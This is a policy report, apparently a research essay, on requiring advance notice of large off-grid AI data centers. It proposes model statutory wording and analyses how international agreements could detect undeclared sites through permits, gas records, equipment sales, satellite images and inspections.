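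So the objection matters most for a rule that sets its threshold in computing capacity, which an authority could enforce only with chip sales records or inspections. If the threshold is in megawatts, the authority can use images directly. Under either rule, it couldn't tell from an image which company is using the chips, and Epoch often can't determine this even after studying permits.

### How early images give notice

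Images show construction, so they give no warning while a project is only a plan. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes developers that stay behind holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. An image of a field doesn't show that Wildcat has bought it. Even the fenced yards at Ajman in May 2024 could have been for many purposes.

Construction of a new campus is visible long before the campus opens. Google started clearing land in Omaha in November 2021, and Epoch estimates that the first building opened in April 2024, more than 28 months later. Epoch estimates that the first two buildings opened six and eight months after their roofs were finished, but these gaps are partly assumptions because it uses the roofs to help date the openings. An authority that needed 180 days' notice would have to act by the time a roof was complete, and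 preferably when the land was cleared. Construction can also stop, and an authority that relied on the original schedule might not notice. Epoch saw work on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin campus pause in January 2025.

Reused buildings and trailer-mounted turbines shorten this warning to a few months, as at both xAI sites. An authority would have needed a sharp image of the right place within that time. Even at Ajman, a well-documented site, the free high-resolution images have a 138-day gap between November 2024 and April 2025, longer than xAI took to build Colossus 1.

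## Writing a notice rule that covers every power source

Satellite images work best on sites an authority already knows about, so a law still has to require someone to report sites to it. Several governments require data centers to file reports or have proposed doing so. None of these rules would give an authority early notice of every self-powered site, but a drafter can borrow from all of them.

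### What existing laws count, and when

| Rule | What it counts | When the report is due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data center reporting | Installed IT power of 500 kW or more | By May 15 each year, for the previous year | In force |
| California AB 1577, reports to the state | Electrical capacity of 10 MW or more | When the site first gets power, then at least yearly | Signed September 21, 2026 |
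| California AB 1577, reports to cities and counties | The same | With the application for a discretionary permit | Signed September 21, 2026 |
| US proposal on computing clusters | More than 10^20 operations a second | Quarterly, covering plans for the next six months | Never finished |
| US energy survey | 1 MW or more | Yearly | Proposed November 27, 2026 |

The European duty covers off-grid sites, because operators measure energy at every supply, including backup generators. But the reports cover past operation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), the first report is due 16 months after opening for a site that opens in early January, and four and a half months after opening for one that opens in late December. The report names the owner and operator but not the customers who rent space, and it gives the municipality instead of the address.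 The Commission has since proposed amendments, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), so a drafter should check the current text.

California's governor signed seven data center laws on the same day, according to Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). Two of the main ones work through special electricity rates, according to Pillsbury (2026), so they would have little effect on a site that buys no grid power. AB 1577 is the most useful of the seven for reaching such sites. An earlier version required a report once the electric utility energized the site, according to a California Senate analysis. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), drops the mention of the utility, so a site that starts on its own turbines has to report too.

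One reference to the grid remains, in the requirement that the owner or operator give the site's expected peak "as submitted per the load interconnection request". An off-grid site has no such request, and a developer that needs 1,000 megawatts but asks the grid for 250 could truthfully report 250. The state could work out the rest from the on-site generation figures it also collects, but only after the site has power.

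Cities and counties will learn of projects earlier, because a developer applying for a discretionary permit, which officials can refuse or attach conditions to, must estimate the site's yearly energy use and its on-site generation by type. This requirement may be the closest thing in US law to advance notice of a self-powered data center, although it covers all data centers of 10 megawatts or more, not just AI ones. It could miss a reused building, like the one xAI leased for Colossus 1, if the zoning already allows a data center there.

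The rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) based reporting on computing capacity, whatever the power source. A company that planned its cluster well ahead would have reported it three to six months before acquiring it, because notices were due every three months and each covered the next six. If the rule had been in force when xAI leased its first Memphis building, and xAI already planned a cluster above the threshold, a notice would have been due on April 15, 2024, 139 days before the chips started running. But a company that decided on a cluster just after one quarterly date and acquired it before the next would have reported it only after acquiring it.

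The proposal seems to be dead. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the executive order behind it is no longer in effect, and OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report* doesn't list the proposal among the Commerce Department's finished actions for fiscal 2025. No final rule or notice of withdrawal has turned up. The department relied on the Defense Production Act to collect the information, and that statute doesn't depend on the order, so a later administration could try again.

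In the newest federal effort, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, proposed a yearly survey of about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments close on January 26, 2027. The agency's pilot surveys asked about behind-the-meter generation, according to an EIA letter. The yearly survey should eventually give an authority a good list of existing sites to check its notices against.

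### Count all the power the site will use

A rule should measure the site's demand, not the size of any one supply. The model wording below uses a 50-megawatt threshold, which matches several of the proposed grid rules.

> This law applies to any data center site with planned site power of 50 megawatts or more. "Planned site power" means the most electricity the site will draw at one time after the developer completes every planned phase. It includes electricity from the grid and from any other source, whoever owns or rents the equipment and wherever it stands, including on other land or across a state or national border. "Site" means all data center buildings within 10 kilometers of each other that share an owner, an operator, a main customer or a private power plant.

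The main alternative to measuring planned demand is to count the generators' nameplate capacity, as Ohio does for siting approval. An inspector can read nameplate capacity off the machines, whereas demand is partly a forecast. But it is misleading at co-located sites. Susquehanna's generating capacity is 2,520 megawatts, while the data center there is 480 megawatts. At Abilene, adding the turbines to the grid connection would count much of the same demand twice. Nameplate capacity works better as a fallback. If a developer can't document its planned demand, the authority could use the sum of the generators' capacity and the grid capacity requested. That total is nearly always too high, so the developer would have a good reason to produce its own figure.

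Developers will also dispute what counts as a planned phase. The rule could treat a phase as planned once the developer has described it to an investor, a supplier or a public body. At Abilene, the notice would then have had to cover the full 1.2 gigawatts from the July 2024 announcement. Companies exaggerate to investors, so some notices will be too large. For an authority that wants early notice, that is a much smaller problem than a figure that is too low, such as one that counts only the 220 megawatts that the utility's existing plants will supply to Meta's 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso.

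The 10-kilometer distance comes from Epoch AI's method for grouping buildings. US air law instead groups equipment on adjacent land under common control. Courts already know that test, but it might separate xAI's data center from its turbines a mile away. The EU has each data center on a campus report separately. That matters little with a 500-kilowatt threshold, but with a 50-megawatt threshold, a campus of six 40-megawatt buildings would never have to report. A landlord may not know that its tenant also rents a building eight kilometers away, so the rule should let the landlord rely on the tenant's written answer.

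### A fixed megawatt line covers more computing each year

Chips do more work per watt with each generation, so a site just below a fixed power threshold holds more computing capacity every year. Google's Omaha campus is convenient for measuring this because Epoch AI estimates that every building there has 79 megawatts of IT power. Dividing each building's H100-equivalents by 79 gives its computing capacity per megawatt. The table applies these results to a site at the 50-megawatt threshold, which has 40 megawatts of IT power if cooling and losses add 25% to that. The last column gives the site power needed to reach 10^20 operations a second, the threshold in the 2024 proposal. Epoch's figures imply that this takes about 50,600 H100-equivalents, counting operations on 8-bit numbers.

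| Omaha building | Running from | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | H100-equivalents at a 50 MW site | Site power for 10^20 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 506 | 20,000 | 125 MW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 608 | 24,000 | 104 MW |
| 3 | June 2026 | 1,405 | 56,000 | 45 MW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 3,848 | 154,000 | 16 MW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 5,076 | 203,000 | 12 MW |

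In 2026, a 50-megawatt line is therefore close to the 2024 proposal's computing threshold. By mid-2028, a developer could install four times that much computing and still stay just under 50 megawatts. Between the first and third buildings, computing capacity per megawatt grew about 1.6-fold a year, and including the projections for the last two raises the average to 1.7. These are estimates for one company's chips, and Google hadn't started the last two buildings as of May 2026, so the rate could easily be wrong.

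Whether this matters depends on the authority's concern. If it wants to know about the most powerful models of each year, a fixed threshold may be good enough, because those models will probably keep needing very large sites. If it worries about what anyone can do with a given amount of computing, the threshold has to fall. At the Omaha rate, it would fall from 50 megawatts to about 10 in three years, the same as California's floor.

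A drafter could instead add a second test:

> This law also applies to any site whose equipment will be able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second in AI training.

Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Such thresholds do have practical problems. The 2024 proposed rule didn't specify a number format, and counting 16-bit operations would roughly halve a chip's score. A gas supplier also doesn't know how many operations its customer's chips can perform. The computing test should therefore apply only to the developer and the chips' owner, while suppliers should use a threshold in megawatts.

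### Make notice due at the earliest event

Every signal in the earlier sections misses some kind of site. Socrates made no known grid request for its new buildings, fuel cells barely show up in air permits, and a solar site needs no gas. A rule triggered by whichever event comes first is much harder to avoid than one triggered by a single event.

> The developer must notify the authority within 14 days after the first of these events: the developer or a supplier (a) asks a utility or grid operator to connect the site, to increase its load, or to change a power plant's connection so that the plant can supply the site; (b) applies for an air permit, a siting approval or a pipeline approval for the site or its power supply; (c) signs a contract for gas or electricity for the site; or (d) orders, rents or reserves generators, fuel cells, solar panels or batteries for the site; (e) a temporary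 generator arrives at the site; or (f) building or fitting-out work begins there. Nobody may run AI chips at the site until 180 days after the developer controls the land and has filed a complete notice.

A single deadline, such as 180 days before the chips start, would be simpler and wouldn't need a new entry for each new way to generate power, but it would be harder to enforce. Only the developer knows the planned start date, and an authority couldn't prove a notice was late until the chips were running. The events above leave dated documents with other companies and agencies. The ban on early starts gives the developer its own reason to file and makes any dispute over an event's date minor.

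The same ban will draw the strongest objection, that it delays AI projects worth millions of dollars a day. It should not delay most projects. *Powering AI*, Abreu's review of state policies, reports that data centers typically take one to two years to develop, so a developer that files when it gets the land can usually fit the 180 days into that time. Projects that reuse a building and rent their turbines would be delayed. A government that finds this too costly could let the authority shorten the period for developers that answer its questions quickly. I expect developers to ask for this often, so the authority needs enough staff to handle the requests.

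An early trigger also brings in projects that nobody will build, as grid queues do. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes how utilities and states are trying to weed these projects out with large-load tariffs and other measures. A notice rule can use a lighter filter. Under the wording above, the 180 days don't begin until the developer controls the land, so it gains nothing by filing for sites it doesn't control. Notices could also lapse after two years unless the developer renews them.

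### Make suppliers report too

The European and Californian rules each make one party report, which limits paperwork and makes it clear whom to fine. The risk is that nobody may fit the definition of that party when the duty applies. AB 1577 puts the permit-stage duty on the "owner or operator", which it defines as whoever oversees daily operations of the whole facility, but nobody does that before construction. According to CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026), an earlier version named the "owner or developer", and legislators replaced "developer" with "operator". A court would probably read the law sensibly, but a new rule shouldn't depend on that.

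> These companies must each notify the authority: (a) the developer, meaning any company that controls the site or has agreed to build the data center; (b) any company that agrees to supply the site with at least 25 megawatts of electricity or generating equipment; and (c) any company that agrees to supply or carry at least 5.5 million cubic feet of gas a day for the site's power. A supplier must report the customer, the location, the amount and the delivery date. If the buyer has no site yet, the supplier must report that, and the buyer must notify the authority when it chooses a site or resells.

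The supplier thresholds are half the site threshold, so that two suppliers sharing a 50-megawatt site would both report. At the rate calculated earlier, 5.5 million cubic feet of gas a day runs about 25 megawatts of generators. Each supplier should add up all its orders from one customer.

Reports from several companies let the authority compare figures. At Nexus Hubbard in Texas, the pending air permit covers about seven times as much power as the contracted gas could generate, and an official with both documents would know to ask about the gap. The developer's notice should also name the chips' owner, their main user and the parent company of each. Utilities generally don't have this information. Abreu cites research showing that operators rarely tell utilities what hardware they use or what it is for.

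Suppliers also sell to hospitals, steel mills and oilfield companies, so the authority could receive many irrelevant reports. To avoid this, a supplier could ask each large buyer in writing whether the order is for a data center, and report only if the buyer says yes or doesn't answer. Buyers may lie, but a false written answer is much easier to punish than silence. The reports would still include bitcoin mines and ordinary cloud data centers, because a generator maker can't tell them apart from AI sites, but the authority can use the developer's notice to do so.

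The extra paperwork looks small compared with the projects. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year and that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. At an assumed $150 an hour, each company would spend about $50,000, which 100 megawatts of AI computing earns in less than half an hour. A 50-megawatt rule would cover more companies, but they would have to report far less than under the 2024 proposal, which also included questions about models and their safety tests.

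Political resistance may matter more than the hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a water-reporting bill in 2025 because he was reluctant to impose "rigid reporting requirements" on the industry, according to Mayer Brown (2025). He signed the seven laws a year later, even though tech and business groups said the laws singled out data centers (Miller, 2026, *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor*). By then legislators had cut back AB 1577, dropping monthly filing and raising the floor from 500 kilowatts to 10 megawatts. The law also directs the state to reduce duplicate filings, and a national rule could do the same by accepting a copy of a state permit application in place of a new form.

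### Protect trade secrets and site data

Trade secrecy is as much an obstacle to developers' notices as to reports of equipment orders. The California legislature considered letting owners withhold data that would expose trade secrets, but removed that exemption. The final law requires owners to report the data and lets them claim that the state may not disclose it. A notice rule should do the same, because an exemption from reporting would cover exactly the facts the authority wants.

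> The authority must keep each notice confidential until building work begins. It may then publish the site's location, planned site power and developer. It must not publish the customers, the suppliers or the planned start date without their consent. The authority may publish totals only if they cover at least three companies.

EU law keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential and publishes totals for each member country. Totals protect a site in Germany better than they protect the only large campus in a small country, because that country's total would be close to the campus's own figure. The three-company minimum avoids this problem.

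A fully public register would let neighbors, journalists and rival companies notice a missing site, which would give the authority a lot of free help. For this reason, the wording makes part of the notice public once construction starts, when the site is usually visible to satellites anyway.

The security objection is more serious than the commercial one. Opponents of AB 1577 warned that detailed reports on data centers would endanger critical infrastructure. A list of every large AI site, with its fuel supplier and start date, would interest saboteurs and foreign intelligence services. An off-grid site with one gas line has no other supply if someone cuts it. Epoch AI already publishes satellite images of 96 sites, so much of the list is public. The new risk comes mainly from the plans and supply contracts. The authority should not collect floor plans, network diagrams or control settings,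 which it doesn't need for early notice, and should keep supplier reports separate from the main register.

### Require updates when the power changes

Bridge power is the part of a plan most likely to change. xAI's consultant gave Mississippi three different turbine counts in less than a month, and the site later grew from 18 turbines to more than 50.

> For each quarter until the site is complete, the notice must state the most power the site could draw from all sources combined. The developer must update the notice before (a) the site exceeds any of these figures, (b) a temporary source stays past its stated end date or becomes permanent, (c) the site connects to or disconnects from the grid, or (d) new chips double the site's computing capacity. An increase of 50 megawatts or more above the stated maximum counts as a new site, but the 180 days apply only to the added power.

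The quarterly figures address the problem at Abilene, where the grid schedule alone would not have shown how much power the turbines could add. They also reduce the number of updates, since a developer that declares its real maximum can install generators up to that level without sending another notice. AB 1577 requires an update after any "substantive change" but doesn't define the term, so a company could argue that adding nine turbines to a site that already had 18 was not substantive.

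Another option is a fixed schedule, like the quarterly notices in the 2024 proposal. Officials would find it easier to enforce because a missing form is obvious, but developers could bring in equipment by trailer well before the next notice was due. A short yearly confirmation that includes the site's actual peak demand would add most of the enforcement benefit, and it would also reveal which developers had declared far more than they built.

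The item on chips covers a change that would not appear in any power record. If Google refitted its first Omaha building with the chips Epoch projects for the fifth, the building's computing capacity would rise from 40,000 to 401,000 H100-equivalents on the same 79 megawatts, so nobody would request a connection, order a generator or apply for a permit.

### No exemption for mobile equipment

> A generator counts whether it is on a foundation, a trailer or a barge, no matter how long it stays or how another law classifies it.

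Shelby County's 364-day allowance and Mississippi's exemption for "mobile sources" let xAI start both of its Memphis data centers without an air permit. An appeal could revive the Mississippi exemption, and EPA could still exempt some portable turbines. A notice rule should therefore cover the same power sources regardless of how air law changes.

The rule probably doesn't need an exemption for emergency power, though there is a reasonable case for one. A data center that loses its grid connection in a storm may need rented turbines within hours, and its staff shouldn't have to fill in forms first. But the rule measures demand, and a 100-megawatt site that switches entirely to turbines for three weeks still draws 100 megawatts, so it has nothing to update unless it stays off the grid. Sites that opened before the law took effect should file one notice within six months, so that they don't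 have to file their first during an emergency. Construction generators are rarely a concern, because the trigger applies only to sites that will reach 50 megawatts, and those will usually have filed already.

### Six sites under both triggers

The table compares the model rule with a rule that relies only on load requests. It uses the earliest public dates, so notice under the model rule would often have come sooner. Contracts and equipment orders usually precede permits and deliveries, but few of their dates are public.

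| Site | Load-request trigger | First dated event under the model rule | Time from that event to first power or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | By July 2024, for 150 MW, 1 to 2 months ahead | Building work, about May 2, 2024 | 122 days |
| Colossus 2 (Southaven turbines) | No final request by May 2025 | First turbines arrive, August 1, 2025 | 91 to 169 days |
| Socrates | None known for the new buildings | Siting application, March 2025 | 17 months |
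| Abilene | By March 2025, for 1.2 GW, at least 6 months ahead | Building work, June 2024 | 15 months |
| Project Jupiter | None known | Pipeline filing, January 2026 | 12 to 15 months, on current plans |
| Susquehanna | None under the original plan | Request to change the plant's connection, by June 2024 | Depends on when the chips start |

The model rule improves most on a load-request trigger at Socrates and Jupiter, where that trigger would have produced no notice. At Abilene, the start of building work would have triggered the model rule about nine months before March 2025. Someone had certainly filed a load request by then, and probably earlier, so the real gain may be smaller. The authority would also have learned from the notice how fast the campus could grow.

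Drafters can test the rule's wording against Susquehanna. The plant has run for decades, so the data center needed no gas contract, air permit or new generators for its main supply. Building work there would trigger the rule, but the only events tied to the main supply are a change in the plant's connection and a contract for electricity. A drafter who thought only about gas turbines would probably leave both out of the rule.

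The two xAI sites are the hard cases. If xAI had waited for its first turbines at Southaven and then used the full 14 days to file, the 180-day period would have ended on February 11, 2026. That is 103 days after the photographs of running turbines and 25 days after Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational. If xAI had filed on March 7, 2025, when the local newspaper reported its purchase of the building, the period would have ended on September 3, 2025, before both events.

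## Checking for undeclared sites under an agreement between states

A developer that files its notice late still leaves records with agencies and suppliers that have no reason to hide them. A government that wants to hide a data center controls many of those records. It can exempt the site from permits, classify the files and lay the gas line with its own crews.

If several states agreed to apply a notice rule at home and share the notices they received, each would declare its large AI sites, and the others would want to check that its list was complete. An undeclared site is one above the agreed size that a government left off its list, either on purpose or because the developer never gave notice.

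Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the search for undeclared sites from checks on what declared sites do. They also point out that a state planning to cheat will pick the violation it is least likely to be caught in, so an agreement is only about as strong as its weakest check. If the search for undeclared sites depends on electricity records, the obvious way to cheat is to build a site off the grid.

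### What the proposals assume about power

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, five of which need no permission from the suspected state. One of the five is energy monitoring. The monitoring state would get grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid, then estimate a site's computing from the energy that reaches it. The paper's table of evasion techniques includes "placement of datacenter in power plant". Developers now do this to save time, so an authority can't treat it as a sign of bad faith.

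Koopmanschap and Barten define power monitoring as a search of utility records for loads that stay high and flat all day, and note that it needs the utility's cooperation. Even with that cooperation, the method cannot find an off-grid site, because there is no utility account to search.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, proposes monitoring off-grid generation as well as the grid. But they doubt that monitoring power use would expose a determined state. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could spread a large training run over 20 such clusters. It could also use naval reactors instead of gas. The United States has at least 100 of them, some with an electrical output in the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

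Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's March 2026 *Summary* of their paper repeats the advice. Few companies can make these chips, and an agreement would regulate the chips themselves. Chip tracking also works the same way whatever powers the site.

Tracking new chips doesn't remove the need to search for undeclared sites, because millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. At their ratio of roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, a million chips would need a gigawatt, so the missing chips could still fill a very large hidden site. If states could track every new chip,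 though, they would need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), think that even coarse data on electrical infrastructure could reveal sites missing from a declaration. But a map of the grid would also help an adversary choose targets. They suggest that a secure computer could compare one state's declared grid with another state's estimates and release only the answer to an agreed question. This could still leak information, since a state could choose its inputs to learn more than it should, or discover how much its rival already knows.

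That comparison would miss an off-grid site unless the declaration covered private power plants too. States might find those easier to disclose, because losing a plant that serves one customer doesn't black out a region.

Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, partly because it is hard to trace a power plant to all its customers. This objection is much weaker for off-grid sites. They don't appear in the utility's records, but the plant usually stands beside its only customer, so finding the plant usually leads to the data center.

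The newest work on power monitoring concerns sites that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a workload that the operator declared as inference (running a finished model). The best evasion method escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Such a meter should work just as well on a cable from a private turbine, but inspectors must find the site before they can install one.

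### Three kinds of host state

How much a monitoring state can learn depends on the site's host government. A cooperative host collects notices and shares them. An indifferent host hides nothing but collects little information and forwards even less of it. A concealing host suppresses the evidence.

| Signal | Cooperative host | Indifferent host | Concealing host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and siting permits | Every application | Whatever is already public | Nothing, or false entries |
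| Gas records | Volumes and customers | Reports from foreign suppliers | Imports only |
| Equipment sales | Reports from sellers and buyers | Reports from sellers abroad | Reports from sellers abroad, often with a false buyer |
| Satellite images | Images and visits to check them | Images | Images of whatever the state can't disguise |
| Insiders | Interviews and protected reports | Tips | Rare tips, and espionage |

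Permits are the least useful signal when checking on a hostile government, because that government issues them. Even a government that isn't trying to hide a site may not require a permit, as when Mississippi accepted that xAI's trailer-mounted turbines didn't need one. A country without a public records law might never have released the correspondence about that decision.

Gas records are a slightly better check when the gas crosses a border, because the exporting country has its own figures. But a single site uses little gas compared with a country's total supply. A 100-megawatt plant burns about 22 million cubic feet a day, which a country with its own gas fields could easily supply without importing more.

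Equipment sales are more promising because the seller is often in another country. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's imports of critical computing hardware with the needs of its declared facilities. States could do the same for generators. Suppose a country imports 600 megawatts of gas engines and its declared plants account for 350. The other 250 megawatts could support about 143 megawatts of IT power after the usual allowance for spares and cooling, or 71,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. But the engines may equally have gone to mines and factories, so the gap is only a reason to ask the country where they went.

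The exporting government could check who is buying turbines and engines. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a US program that checks the buyers of American defense exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A similar check on large orders of turbines and engines would need no help from the country where the machines end up. It would miss machines sold domestically and used ones resold abroad. It would also heavily burden an ordinary industrial trade, so it should probably apply only to orders of 25 megawatts or more, the supplier threshold in the model rule.

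Satellites don't need a government's permission to pass overhead, and a government hiding a data center can't stop them. Wasil and colleagues expect such a government to build underground or pump waste heat into a large body of water. A site that generates its own power from gas is harder to hide, because turbines need air and somewhere to release their exhaust. Sensors that detect underground construction already exist, according to Scher and Thiergart, though they may not distinguish a data center from other tunnels.

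Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an inspector can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in a state that is hiding its sites, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to hide. At their ratio of chips to power, that is 10 to 100 megawatts, so a hostile state might be able to hide a site that exceeds a 50-megawatt threshold. They admit that their evidence on concealment is thin, and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than public research suggests.

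Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier records and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a state can evade each one. To find hidden sites without new technology, they trust whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people. The published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini have 287, 529 and 1,254 names and probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would also provide for interviews with cooling technicians and hardware vendors.

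An off-grid site adds turbine mechanics, gas crews and control-room staff to that list. Many of them could report that a power plant has an unusual customer without knowing anything about AI. Financial rewards may encourage them to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite a US securities case in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch.

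A state hiding a project can use a small, vetted group and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs, which would weaken these methods over time. Construction will probably be the last part of a project to involve people who could reveal it.

Hiding a site from one detection method can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would miss, but building it might require one of the few companies that know how. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 verification mechanisms and groups those for covert projects separately from those for monitoring declared organizations and chips.

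### Hosts outside the United States

For now, most self-powered sites are in the United States, where permit files are fairly open and journalists read them. An agreement designed around American records could work poorly elsewhere.

Countries differ in who may sell electricity directly to a single customer, and therefore in which records exist. Negotiators should ask each party which agency approves a private power plant, whether a plant may serve one customer without going through a utility, and who supplies the gas. If a government owns the utility, the gas company and the developer, then permits, gas records and purchase orders aren't really separate signals, because one decision could suppress all of them.

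Khazna's site in Ajman is the Gulf case with the best public evidence. FAS checked it by satellite without any help from the government. That is encouraging for monitoring in countries with governments that neither help nor obstruct it, although Khazna had already announced the project.

### How many sites a combined search would miss

Suppose that permits and gas records reveal an off-grid site with a probability of 0.6, equipment sales with a probability of 0.5, and satellite images with a probability of 0.8. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for hidden sites. If the signals are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

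0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

A site on the grid would also leave a connection request. If that request had a 0.9 chance of revealing the site, the chance of missing it would fall to 0.4%, so a site that generates its own power is ten times as likely to be missed.

The signals aren't independent when a government is hiding the site. Suppose that in one case in five the state suppresses all the records, including equipment sales, so that only images still work. The miss rate becomes:

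(0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.072, or about 7%.

Deliberately hidden sites are only a fifth of the total here, but they make up more than half of the misses. The grid signal also matters less than it seemed to, because a state that suppresses permits would suppress connection requests too. If one in five grid-connected sites were also deliberately hidden, the miss rate for grid-connected sites would be about 4%.

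| Off-grid sites, with these assumptions | Share of sites missed |
|---|---|
| No suppression | 4% |
| Records suppressed in one case in five | 7% |
| The same, and images find only 30% of the hidden sites | 17% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that an insider reveals a hidden site | 10% |

The third row is more realistic for a hostile state, because a government that suppresses records will usually try to defeat satellites too. A country that particularly distrusts one rival should use the figures for hidden sites alone rather than the average. The chance of missing a hidden site is 20% if images work as usual and 70% if they don't.

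Splitting a project among many small sites makes each one harder to find but gives the searchers more chances. If a project uses 20 sites of 6 megawatts each and the chance of finding each site is 20%, the chance of finding at least one is about 99%. If the chance for each site is 2%, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 33%. All 20 would be far below a 50-megawatt threshold, so inspectors could find every site without finding a violation unless the agreement added up the sites that one organization uses for the same training run.

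### False alarms among ordinary gas plants

Most gas plants have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten list other users that draw steady power, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses. They also cite 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10.3 gigawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. A bitcoin mine is the hardest of these to rule out from the air, because it is also a building full of hot computers.

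Assume, again only for illustration, that a country has 1,000 ordinary gas plants of a suspicious size and five undeclared AI sites. Each of the three signals wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary plants. The results depend on how many signals an authority wants before it acts:

| Signals needed | AI sites found, out of 5 | Ordinary plants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4.8 | 143 |
| At least two | 3.5 | 7 |
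| All three | 1.2 | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring two signals removes nearly all the false alarms but raises the share of sites missed from 4% to 30%. If a state hiding sites has suppressed every signal except the images, the authority never gets a second signal and never acts on any of those sites.

A sensible compromise is to ask a question after one signal and demand a visit only after a second. An unconvincing answer would count as the second signal. A small office could manage the resulting 150 or so questions a year. If ordinary answers cleared 95% of the innocent plants, about seven would still face a visit, along with the AI sites whose cover stories had failed.

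Most plants that don't power an undeclared data center should be easy to clear. A plant that sells power to the public has transmission lines leading away from it, and the grid operator has records of what it delivered. Private plants that serve a factory or a mine are harder to clear. The owner can show what the site produces, and an analyst can check whether the images show ore piles, storage tanks or rows of chillers.

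### From a query to a visit

Baker and colleagues set out a series of steps for responding to ambiguous evidence, each more demanding than the last, starting with a request for clarification. They cite a study of arms control that favors handling these requests through a permanent commission of experts, because it can settle misunderstandings before they lead to accusations.

Suppose images show 12 new turbines beside a large building, with no declared site nearby. The other party would ask who owns the plant, what its capacity is and who uses the power. The host could answer that the building is a data center below the threshold, that it is a factory, or that the site should have been declared. In the last case, the host should be able to add the site with little or no penalty the first time, because the developer may not have told its own government about it, and a state won't correct its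 list if it expects to be punished for doing so.

If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the next step is a focused investigation with more images, interviews and records. An energy balance works well for a plant that also sells to the grid. Suppose gas deliveries average 44 million cubic feet a day, enough to generate about 200 megawatts, but the grid operator's meters show only 80 megawatts leaving the site. Something nearby is using the other 120 megawatts, which is enough for 96 megawatts of IT power, or 48,000 chips. At a fully off-grid plant, the whole output needs explaining. The host could falsify these records too, but it would have to keep the gas and power records consistent with each other and with the images.

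A visit comes next. Wasil and colleagues describe several precedents:

- The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, in which one state asks for a visit to a suspect site at short notice.
- New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometers.

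The last figure is useful for self-powered sites because the data center can be some distance from its generators, as it is across the state line from Southaven. A circle around a suspect plant with a radius of 10 kilometers, the grouping distance in the model rule, covers about 314 square kilometers. Inspectors could start at the generators and follow the cables. If the cables led to an aluminum smelter, inspectors could confirm that without seeing any code or models.

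Harack and colleagues warn that a state can abuse challenge inspections by requesting visits for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A yearly quota would limit this. In the example above, 18 visits would be enough to check all seven remaining false alarms and all five real sites. The rules could also let the host cover unrelated equipment, as nuclear inspections do. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that they can admit inspectors later. A hidden site inside a military base would be the hardest to resolve, since the host would have a plausible reason to refuse.

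The agreement should state whether refusing to cooperate with checks counts as a violation or as evidence of one. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that an uncooperative state is violating the rules, and they suggest that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Without such a clause, a state could delay checks for months while it kept running its chips.

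In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the other parties demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. But cutting the grid connection doesn't stop a site that has its own turbines. Scher and Thiergart say that outsiders who want to confirm a shutdown would need to know about the site's own generators, and that thermal images might help. At a site with no grid supply, cold turbines and cold chillers would be good evidence that the chips had stopped, if inspectors had also checked the batteries and backup generators.
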